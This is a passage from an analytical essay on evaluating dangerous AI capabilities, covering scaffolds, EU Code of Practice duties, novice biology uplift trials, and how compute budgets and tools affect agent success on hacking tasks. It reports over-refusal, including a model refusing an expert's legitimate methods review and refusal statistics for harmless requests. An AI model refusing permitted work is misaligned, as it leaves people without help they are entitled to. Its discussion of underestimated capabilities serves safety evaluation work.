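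Some early company policies defined the margin by how much further a model could be developed rather than by test scores. Barnett and Thiergart write that Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to test for *precursor capabilities*, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer can train it somewhat further before the next test. The plan fails if the dangerous ability appears with the precursor or too soon after it. A better elicitation method could cause this, since it may improve a model's performance on easy and hard tasks at the same time.

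### Forecasting the gains

To set g and r, an evaluator has to predict how much others will improve on the test. One source is the record of past improvements. The move from CORE-Agent to Claude Code on CORE-Bench, before any regrading, gives four data points, each from one run per scaffold:

| Model | Tasks solved with CORE-Agent | Tasks solved with Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |
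| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |

A forecaster who had seen only the three older models would have expected Opus 4.5 to gain about three tasks. A cautious forecaster who used the largest past gain would have predicted eight, half the actual gain. The average of past gains is a poor guide here because the gain depends on how well a particular scaffold suits a particular model.

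An evaluator can also sort failed runs by cause to estimate how much ordinary effort would raise the tested maximum. If the model refused, gave up with most of its budget unused, or failed because a tool was badly formatted, a small fix would probably turn the failure into a success, and a cautious evaluator can count it as one. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, there is no obvious fix, and the failure is better evidence of a limit. Other failures fall in between because a fix for one task would hurt performance on others, as when an agent checks its work so thoroughly that it runs out of budget. This estimate mostly leaves out the gain from a new idea like Naptime's, which changes how the model works on the problem.

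### When to test again

Since forecasts can miss by this much, the timing of the next test matters a great deal. Developers can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it write a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that can prompt an update include giving the model new tools and letting it use more inference compute (the computing power it uses while working on a task), neither of which changes the model's weights.

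OpenAI's examples in its own account of these duties are further training after the main training run, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. They don't include tools or inference compute, although a new integration may well bring new tools. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed.

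Most of these triggers depend on something the developer does or notices. If an outsider builds a better scaffold, the model can do more even though the developer has changed nothing, and a developer who does not look for such scaffolds may conclude that capabilities are the same as before. OpenAI does commit to monitoring new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed. On CORE-Bench, an outsider openly overturned the published score in about a week, but an attacker with the same scaffold would have had no reason to report the result.

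Like Clymer's bounding adversary, the time-limited bound therefore depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Barnett and Thiergart would still object that no one can set an upper limit on r, because a single new method can add more in a day than years of steady improvement. Clymer answers that testers can read about a new method as easily as a terrorist can, but this answer is much weaker against a state whose own researchers may find the method first and keep it secret.

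## The case for testing the configurations people will use

The dispute over ceilings and lower bounds is about the best score anyone can get from a model. Supporters of a third view want evaluators to also measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They also want evaluators to measure who can reach the dangerous level, since a novice may get nothing out of a configuration that an expert team spent a month building.

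### A maximum, a frequency and an actor's reach

The upper envelope U(t) is a *maximum*. It shows whether a dangerous result is possible for someone. A *frequency* depends on how many people use each configuration. Suppose people use a model N times a month, a share w(c) of these uses takes place in configuration c, and each use of c leads to harm with probability h(c). The expected number of harmful events a month is

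N × Σ w(c) h(c),

summed over all configurations in C.

In an invented example, a specialist scaffold gets 1,000 uses a month and one in a hundred ends in harm, which makes 10 harmful events. An ordinary chat application gets 100 million uses and one in a million ends in harm, which makes 100. The application is ten thousand times safer per use but causes ten times as many harmful events, and an evaluator who tested only the specialist scaffold would miss them. The probability of harm per use, h(c), covers accidents and misbehaviour as well as misuse, so it depends on the model's propensity, which may change with the scaffold. The comparison also treats all harmful events as equally bad. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, whether it can happen at all matters more than the monthly count.

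Let C_a be the configurations that actor a can obtain, and let s_a(c,t) be the chance that a succeeds at task t using c. The actor's *reach* on t is the maximum of s_a(c,t) over C_a, which is the best that a can do with the model. A novice's reach can fall short of U(t) because the novice cannot build the best configuration, or has it but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Clymer's bounding adversary is meant to exceed every attacker's reach, but the method gives no estimate of by how much.

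A single maximum can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. In this invented example, the developer requires safeguards for any model with a maximum of 0.55 or more:

| Model | Expert team's chance of success | Novice's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Model X gets safeguards and model Y does not. But if two expert teams and 100 novices each try once to cause harm, the expected number of successes is 6.2 with X and 31 with Y.

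### What the EU Code requires

European rules require tests of both kinds. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and Schaake chaired, sets out the rules for elicitation in Appendix 3.2. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. At a minimum, they must also:

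1. match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are assessing; and
2. match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tool access.

To work out the expected context, a developer considers the products it plans for the model. It also considers products it knows of that already run on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use for the new one. For example, a developer whose last model ran inside another company's popular coding agent would test its new model in an equivalent agent.

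The second duty is useful when a product's scaffold beats the presumed strongest one on some tasks, or when the danger comes from what the model tends to do. It would be redundant if one configuration dominated all the others and only capability mattered, because no product could then outperform the configuration already tested. Appendix 3.2 applies to propensities and effects as well as capabilities. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also includes the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, which a measure of maximum capability leaves out.

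Developers' published reports have mostly covered tests of a model's strongest configuration. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a table from a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five had disclosed nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported extra attempts, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, all of which tend to raise scores. The table records no attempt to copy the set-up of a particular product. Developers may since have had more reason to test product set-ups, because the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

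### 153 novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how far novices can get comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models, but the staff gave no protocols or technical help.

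The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

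People with language models did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

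This result rules out much less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests planning trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. Hong and colleagues' trial gives good evidence against an effect that large, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

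The trial also showed a wide gap between the models' test scores and what novices achieved with them. One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026). Forecasters had expected much more from the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. Hong and colleagues give the forecast completion rates as 12% without language models and 27% with them.

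Part of the gap came from how the participants used the models. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped the model diagnose the problem. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate the help that untrained novices get, and that their trial may understate what novices with more practice could do. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

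Novices also fell short of the maximum on tasks that need no manual skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But the models alone often beat the novices using them. On such tasks, a novice could do better by giving the model the whole task and copying its answer, so a scaffold that lets the model work unaided can bring a novice's results close to the maximum.

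### Better models and newer trials

Models have improved a good deal since the summer of 2025, and the improvement may matter most for novices. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial to learn why people had failed to assemble DNA. The first step was to pick the right fragments from a list, which a model can do from the sequences alone. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with language models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so hands-on skill seemed to be the obstacle.

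But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The higher figure may overstate the novices' laboratory skills, because those who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with. Still, poor advice from the models accounts for some of the failures that people had attributed to inexperience.

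The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer made several of these mistakes. The older models also handled badly written prompts much worse. If newer models need less skill from the user, what novices can do with them can rise faster than the models' maximum capability, and a trial from 2025 is a poor guide to what novices can do in late 2026.

There is little newer evidence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared two open-weight models as aids for novices: the company's own Beam and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trial found no significant difference, and the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection AI has laboratory trials of more capable models under way. The researcher who wrote for METR gives some reasons why such trials are rare. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team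 of four for over a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. It also covered only novices, and a trial of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to design.

### The price of safeguards nobody needed

A developer who acts on the maximum alone may impose safeguards that hinder legitimate users because of a configuration that almost nobody will use. In its own tests, Reflection AI found that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If one in a thousand requests like those in the test were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests, Beam would refuse or redirect 89 of the 100 harmful ones and fail to comply with about 18,500 harmless ones. The share of harmless requests it fails to comply with would presumably be much lower in ordinary conversation, where few requests resemble a safety test.

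bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from a working researcher. A colleague of the researcher asked several models to review a published method for removing human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, gave the highest mark, 85%, to Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, and 75% to Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, and it does not show that Anthropic overestimated what Opus 5.5 could do. But it does show that a refusal may protect very little if a comparable answer is available elsewhere for a few cents.

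The Code takes this drawback into account. It encourages developers to find methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, and it calls for risk assessment proportionate to the risk.

### Why a developer might rely on the maximum anyway

Defenders of testing only the strongest configuration reply that nobody knows at release which configurations people will use. METR's post notes that outside companies may take months to build tools on top of a model, and that users are slow to learn what it can do. On CORE-Bench, a different scaffold nearly doubled the same model's score. A test of today's products can therefore be accurate when it is run but out of date within a few months. The second duty in Appendix 3.2 only partly solves this, because it covers planned products and products built on similar models, but not new kinds of tools.

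They also point out that one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. Suppose that safeguards cost K and would prevent a catastrophe that otherwise has probability p and would do damage L. The safeguards are worth having if pL is greater than K. If L is a thousand times K, they are worth having whenever p is above 0.1%. A trial showing that novices get little help might lower p from 10% to 1%, and the decision would be the same. If L is only twenty times K, p must be above 5%, so the same trial would reverse the decision. Evidence about reach therefore matters most for serious harms that fall well short of catastrophe. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want developers to measure what real users can do, also hold that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

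This reasoning is sound for the gravest harms, but the probability p should include only catastrophes that the safeguards would prevent. It is therefore smaller if attackers can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

METR's post suggests a practical compromise for models whose weights stay with the developer. Developers would build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and use the time to reduce false alarms. Independent groups would run laboratory trials about twice a year, often with several models at once, to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. If a trial found more danger than expected, the developer could still tighten the safeguards. The developer cannot do this once the weights are public, so the case for relying on tests of the strongest configuration is much stronger for open-weight models.

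## Whether more compute always helps

Developers measure a model's work in *tokens*, the word fragments it reads and writes. Giving an agent more compute can mean raising the cap on how many tokens it may use, raising its reasoning effort, or letting it attempt the same task more times, and these behave quite differently. Monotonicity seems easier to believe for compute than for other resources, because an agent that may use more tokens can presumably still do whatever it did with fewer.

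### Caps, effort and attempts

A cap limits the tokens, time or steps an agent may use. If the agent doesn't know the cap, it behaves the same way under a large cap as under a small one until the point where the small one would have stopped it. Let X be the number of tokens the agent has used when it first solves the task. Under a cap of b tokens, it succeeds when X ≤ b, and the probability of this never falls as b increases. So free disposal holds exactly, whether or not the agent chooses well.

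The argument depends on two conditions. First, the run must stop at the first success, or later steps must be unable to undo that success. A coding agent that fixes a bug after one million tokens, continues, and breaks its own fix after three million would have done better with a cap of two million. Second, the agent must not change its approach based on the cap. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may begin with a thorough search and never try the quick trick it would have used with one million.

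Reasoning effort is different because it changes the agent's behaviour from the first token. The user can lower the setting, but an agent running at high effort cannot switch to reasoning as it would have at low effort, so the free disposal lemma doesn't apply.

Higher effort can also make an agent reach its token cap before it finishes a task. Suppose the cap is one million tokens, and each step uses 20,000 tokens at low effort and 50,000 at high effort. The agent can take 50 steps at low effort but only 20 at high effort, so at high effort it cannot finish a task that needs 30 steps, however good each step is.

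Extra attempts leave the earlier ones intact, which sounds like free disposal. However, someone still has to pick out the attempt that worked.

### Five attempts with and without a checker

Take a task that a model solves with probability 0.4 on each independent attempt. If a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution, five attempts fail only when all five are wrong. The chance of success is

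1 − 0.6^5 = 0.92.

Now suppose there is no checker and the evaluator takes a majority vote. In the worst case all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, as they may when the model has a systematic misconception. The correct answer then wins only if at least three of the five attempts are right:

10 × 0.4^3 × 0.6^2 + 5 × 0.4^4 × 0.6 + 0.4^5 = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32.

Five attempts do worse than one here, and the loss grows with the number of attempts:

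| Attempts | Success with a reliable checker | Success by majority vote, wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% |

Voting over several attempts favors the model's most common answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is correct 68% of the time. The vote does better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If they all differ, two correct attempts out of five are enough to win, which happens 91% of the time.

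With a reliable checker, the chance of success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. This never falls as n rises, so success is monotone in the number of attempts. Success is also monotone with a mediocre checker if the user acts on the first answer it accepts. Suppose p is 40% and the checker accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten. Five attempts then succeed 83% of the time, and no number of attempts gets beyond 87%, because the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer first.

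These figures apply to a single task, so an evaluator cannot put a benchmark average into the formula. A model that averages 40% may solve 40% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case it would still score 40% with five attempts.

Success at a hacking task is usually easy to check. An attacker who has a copy of the target can test on it as often as they like whether an exploit runs their command. Even a low success rate is then dangerous, because the attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

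Much laboratory work has no comparable check. A model can write five protocols in a few minutes, but a novice cannot tell which is right without trying them, and each trial takes days and uses up materials. When a culture fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong. Some steps can be checked on a computer. An expert can also reject bad protocols by reading them, so extra attempts help an expert more than a novice.

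*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a bug-finding benchmark, shows the benefit of a checker. An agent gets the source code of a real program and has to construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch. In one of two modes, it can ask a verifier how close its current input comes. Across seven models in the Claude Code scaffold, the verifier raised the average pass rate on the same 60 tasks from 19.3% to 36.4%, and all seven models improved. Without it, some agents stopped after a near miss they could not detect.

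### Higher effort on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-known evidence against monotonicity in compute comes from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, the team tested nine models in 21,730 agent runs, which cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity, which the team postponed because it was hard to integrate.

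Part of the study compared two effort settings of the same model in the same scaffold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the team compared no extended reasoning with "high", and for OpenAI's o4-mini it compared "low" with "high". In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The published scores divide these into 17 drops and 4 ties, against 15 gains. The four largest changes in each direction were:

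| Benchmark and number of tasks | Model | Score, lower to higher effort | Cost of the run, lower to higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (50) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.0% to 32.0% | $180 to $140 |
| TAU-bench Airline (50) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0% to 44.0% | $42 to $35 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45), CORE-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% to 24.4% | $73 to $72 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45), CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% to 42.2% | $412 to $510 |
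| GAIA (165) | o4-mini | 47.9% to 55.8% | $81 to $185 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45), CORE-Agent | o4-mini | 17.8% to 26.7% | $32 to $61 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45), general scaffold | o4-mini | 15.6% to 35.6% | $23 to $45 |
| USACO (307) | o4-mini | 30.9% to 58.0% | $21 to $44 |

TAU-bench Airline consists of customer service requests to an airline, GAIA of research questions, and USACO of problems from a programming contest for students.

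Most of the 36 differences are small enough to be chance. The team could afford only one run for most configurations. If we treat the two runs in a pair as independent samples, a difference has to reach about 20 points on a 50-task benchmark, or 8 points on USACO, to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the 17 drops does (Opus 4.1 on TAU-bench), along with two of the 15 gains (o4-mini on USACO and on CORE-Bench with the general scaffold). About two of the 36 comparisons would pass this test by luck even if effort never mattered, though o4-mini's 27-point gain on USACO is far too large to be luck. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but the drops as a group look much like noise around zero, and the average change over all 36 comparisons is a gain of 0.4 points.

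The paper's main text reports the pattern without explaining it. The costs in its appendix suggest that the pattern arises partly because higher effort often did not mean more compute. The higher-effort run cost less in 14 of the 36 comparisons, and those 14 include 10 of the 17 score drops. In the 22 comparisons where the higher-effort run cost more, scores rose 12 times and fell 7 times. An agent rereads its history at every step, so its cost depends on both the number of steps and the reasoning at each one. The higher-effort runs that cost less probably took fewer steps. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort cost $16 instead of $56 and wrote less than a third as much text, and its score fell from 16.7% to 13.1%.

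The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels mean. The models date from 2025. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that an evaluator cannot assume the highest effort setting is the strongest, but rather weak evidence that more thinking makes agents worse. Leaving effort low can also reduce scores substantially. In a pair outside the 36, Claude Opus 4 in the general scaffold scored 30.3% on GAIA without extended reasoning and 64.8% with it.

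### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Stronger evidence that thinking can make a model perform worse comes from tasks designed to cause this. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes five main tasks of this kind and 15 more that concern safety-relevant behaviour. It uses a stricter standard than the leaderboard comparison, counting a decline only if accuracy falls by more than 2% and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

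Some of the tasks are trivial questions with distracting details added. One asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and adds an irrelevant probability about which varieties they are. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to work the probability into their answer as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better, but they tended to recognise the outline of a famous problem and apply its solution even when the actual question was much simpler.

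Another task is to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Models first made the sensible guess that study time matters most, but with longer reasoning they shifted to features such as sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the models explored more and more possibilities and lost track of the deduction.

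The study found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning. The decline seems to require a misleading element in the task or a long chain of constraints to track. Dangerous real-world tasks can have both. For instance, a hacker sees many irrelevant details about a network, and a long attack has many constraints. The study shows that the decline can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in attacks.

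Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that models answering questions about sound either got much worse or did not consistently improve when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. If an attacker can fine-tune the weights, a tester who finds that long reasoning doesn't help the current model has learned little about what the model could do after the attacker's training.

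A small 2026 result on bug-finding bears on both points. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, at three effort levels on their 60 tasks, once each:

| Effort | Passed with the verifier | Passed without the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 (25.0%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 (28.3%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 (38.3%) | 11 (18.3%) |

The pass rate rises with each increase in effort when the verifier is on, but medium effort scores lowest when it is off. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of effort is not monotone across the two modes. The scores do show this, but the dip is two tasks out of 60, and one more run could easily reverse it. High effort scored best in both modes.

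Results on the same benchmark are a good reason not to leave effort at its default. At the default setting, GLM-5.1 passed 14 tasks with the verifier and one without it, fewer than at any of the three named levels. An evaluator who reported the default score without the verifier would have reported 1.7%, when another effort setting reached 18.3%.

### What happens when the token budget rises

The evidence for large gains concerns token and turn caps rather than effort. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with the AI security company Irregular. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Typical caps in the field had been 10 to 50 times lower. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agents also had a tool that compressed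 their history as they worked.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets and levelled off sooner. Many evaluators had kept token caps low because they had found that extra budget rarely changed a result, which was mostly true until November 2025.

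AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so this hypothetical model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate continued, it would reach 50% after another 3.7 doublings, at about 660 million tokens per attempt. The curve must eventually flatten because success cannot exceed 100%, but its shape between two and 50 million tokens does not show where.

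The same team later widened the experiment in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On difficult academic questions, the gain was about 22% with a limit of five million tokens. The software result matters because AISI had earlier cited METR results suggesting that the cyber pattern might not hold for all software work. The pattern did not hold on HealthBench, a test of health advice, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit, and much less where feedback is weak or missing, which fits the arithmetic of attempts.

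Longer tasks also need more compute. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled human would need. The number of tokens rose almost in proportion to that time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and for many threats those are the important ones. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack from AISI, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

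AISI summarises a model's hacking ability by its *time horizon*, here the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Increasing the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the estimate for the current frontier from about two hours to 14. The trend across the past year's models is about 60% steeper when measured with the larger cap. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a safety margin that covered the shortfall from a low cap last year may be too small for the next model.

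These curves cannot show that more compute never hurts, because AISI plots cumulative success and counts a run as solved from the moment it succeeds, which means the line cannot go down. This is the right way to count when the task is to capture a secret file from a target machine, since nothing the agent does later can undo the capture. The curves do show how much success increases with more compute and where the gains stop.

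### Reading a flat curve

When a model's score stops rising with more compute, the model may have reached the ceiling that evaluators want to measure, as may be the case on HealthBench. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the full paper on this work, warns that weak scaling can also come from the evaluation protocol. If the scaffold has no way to compress the history, an agent may lose track of its work at two million tokens, and its score may stop improving. If the scaffold accepts only one submission, an agent that submits early gains nothing from the rest of its budget. In both cases, changing the scaffold could make the same model's score rise again with more compute.

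The test can also be too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 needed only 2.5 million tokens to solve nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which would take a human up to 12 hours. The curve for such a model flattens because few unsolved tasks remain, so it doesn't show what the model could do with 50 million tokens on a task that would take a human a month.

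A tester can also divide compute between runs in the wrong way. One long run and many short runs with the same total number of tokens are different configurations, and neither is always stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 30% of runs capped at five million tokens and in 60% of runs capped at 50 million. Ten short runs with a checker succeed 1 − 0.7^10 = 97% of the time, for the same maximum number of tokens as the single long run. But on The Last Ones, all ten short runs would fail, because the work doesn't fit into five million tokens.

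AISI and Irregular found in their own data that continuing a run can become wasteful. Irregular's measure, cost per success, is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. On hard tasks it falls at first as the budget grows, then rises because extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. Past that low point, an attacker would usually do better to start a new run. But an evaluator who stops runs there will miss the tasks that only long runs solve.

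### What a test at a large budget covers

A test at a large compute budget also covers smaller budgets if everything else stays the same, the agent doesn't adjust to its budget, and a success cannot be lost. The evaluator can then use the same runs to see which successes came within each smaller budget. If the agent knows its budget, evaluators have to check by experiment whether the large test covers smaller budgets. Assuming that it does is probably a good approximation for hacking tasks, where a success is final and extra budget helps a lot. The assumption is worse for open-ended work such as writing a laboratory protocol, where an agent can keep revising a good answer until it is bad.

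Similarly, a test with many attempts also covers cases with fewer attempts, if there is a checker that the attacker could also use to find a correct attempt. The evaluator should count a task as solved when any attempt solves it. Averaging the attempts or taking a vote could give a lower score than an attacker could reach by retrying with the same model.

A test at the highest effort setting does not cover the lower ones. In the earlier example of 61,440 configurations, testing all four scaffolds at all five effort levels, with the largest budget and every tool, would take 4 × 5 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 runs, a tiny fraction of the number needed to test every configuration. Testing only two or three effort levels would take fewer runs and would probably catch most of the reversals seen so far, since the large ones appear between settings that are far apart.

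Free disposal means an agent can leave tokens unused, but it can't use tokens it doesn't have, so a test doesn't show what a model could do with a larger budget. A model that scores low at 50 million tokens may score much higher at 500 million, and this is likely if its score is still rising with compute at the end of the test. The full paper recommends reporting capability as a function of compute instead of a single number. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped changing as compute rises.

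The relevant budget is what the attacker in the threat model could afford. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A criminal group could afford a hundred such runs on one target, and a state could spend far more on one target than an evaluator would spend on each task in a suite. Token prices also fall, so a budget that only a state can afford when a model is released may become affordable to a criminal group while the model is still in use.

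## Whether more tools always help

Of the assumptions that shrank the earlier count of 61,440 configurations, the one that extra tools never hurt removed by far the most.

Whether an extra tool helps depends on whether the task requires it. An agent with no network access cannot attack a remote server, and an agent that can't run code can't check that an exploit works. For such tasks, adding the missing tool raises the chance of success from zero to whatever the model's skill allows. Other tools are optional, such as a calculator for school arithmetic or a second web search tool for an agent that already has one. They may save time or get in the way. For any one task, most tools on a long list are optional, and nearly all the evidence against monotonicity concerns optional tools.

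### What an unused tool costs

A tool uses up tokens even if the agent never calls it, because the scaffold puts each tool's name, purpose and parameters into the model's context before the task starts. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which five services, including GitHub and Slack, provide 58 tools whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. The model rereads these descriptions at every step. If rereading counts toward a cap of one million tokens, an agent with these 58 tools would have to stop after about 18 steps, even if it read and wrote nothing else.

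An agent also has to choose among its tools. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It found name clashes among 775 tools, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". Even distinct names such as "web_search", "search_web" and "google_search" give an agent little help in choosing. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and filling in its parameters incorrectly, especially when names are similar. Exact duplicates can stop a run before it starts, because model providers reject a request in which two tools share a name, as Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference*. OpenAI also recommends fewer than 20 tools and accepts at most 128, so a configuration with every tool may be impossible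 to run.

Small risks of a wrong choice add up over a long task. If a longer list raises the chance of a fatal tool mistake from 1% to 2% per step, an agent's chance of completing 50 steps without one falls from 61% to 36%.

When an agent calls a tool, perhaps needlessly, the output can fill its context. Half of the 1,312 tools that Microsoft Research successfully called returned 98 tokens or fewer, but 16 returned more than 128,000, which is more than some models can hold at once. Long outputs also make it harder to find the relevant part. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about the data a tool had returned, and lengthened that data from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and Mistral Large's from 72% to 6%.

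Overlapping tools can also leave an agent with inconsistent information about its own work. Microsoft Research gives the example of its agent system Magentic-One, which can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser or a command line. If a developer adds a set of GitHub tools, the system has three ways to do the same job. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser does not switch it in the command line, so one part of the system may keep editing the old branch after another part has switched.

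Microsoft Research uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when it has them all. Its survey shows how many opportunities for interference exist but did not measure how often agents fail because of them. Each of these problems is a way free disposal can fail.

### What a calculator does to school arithmetic

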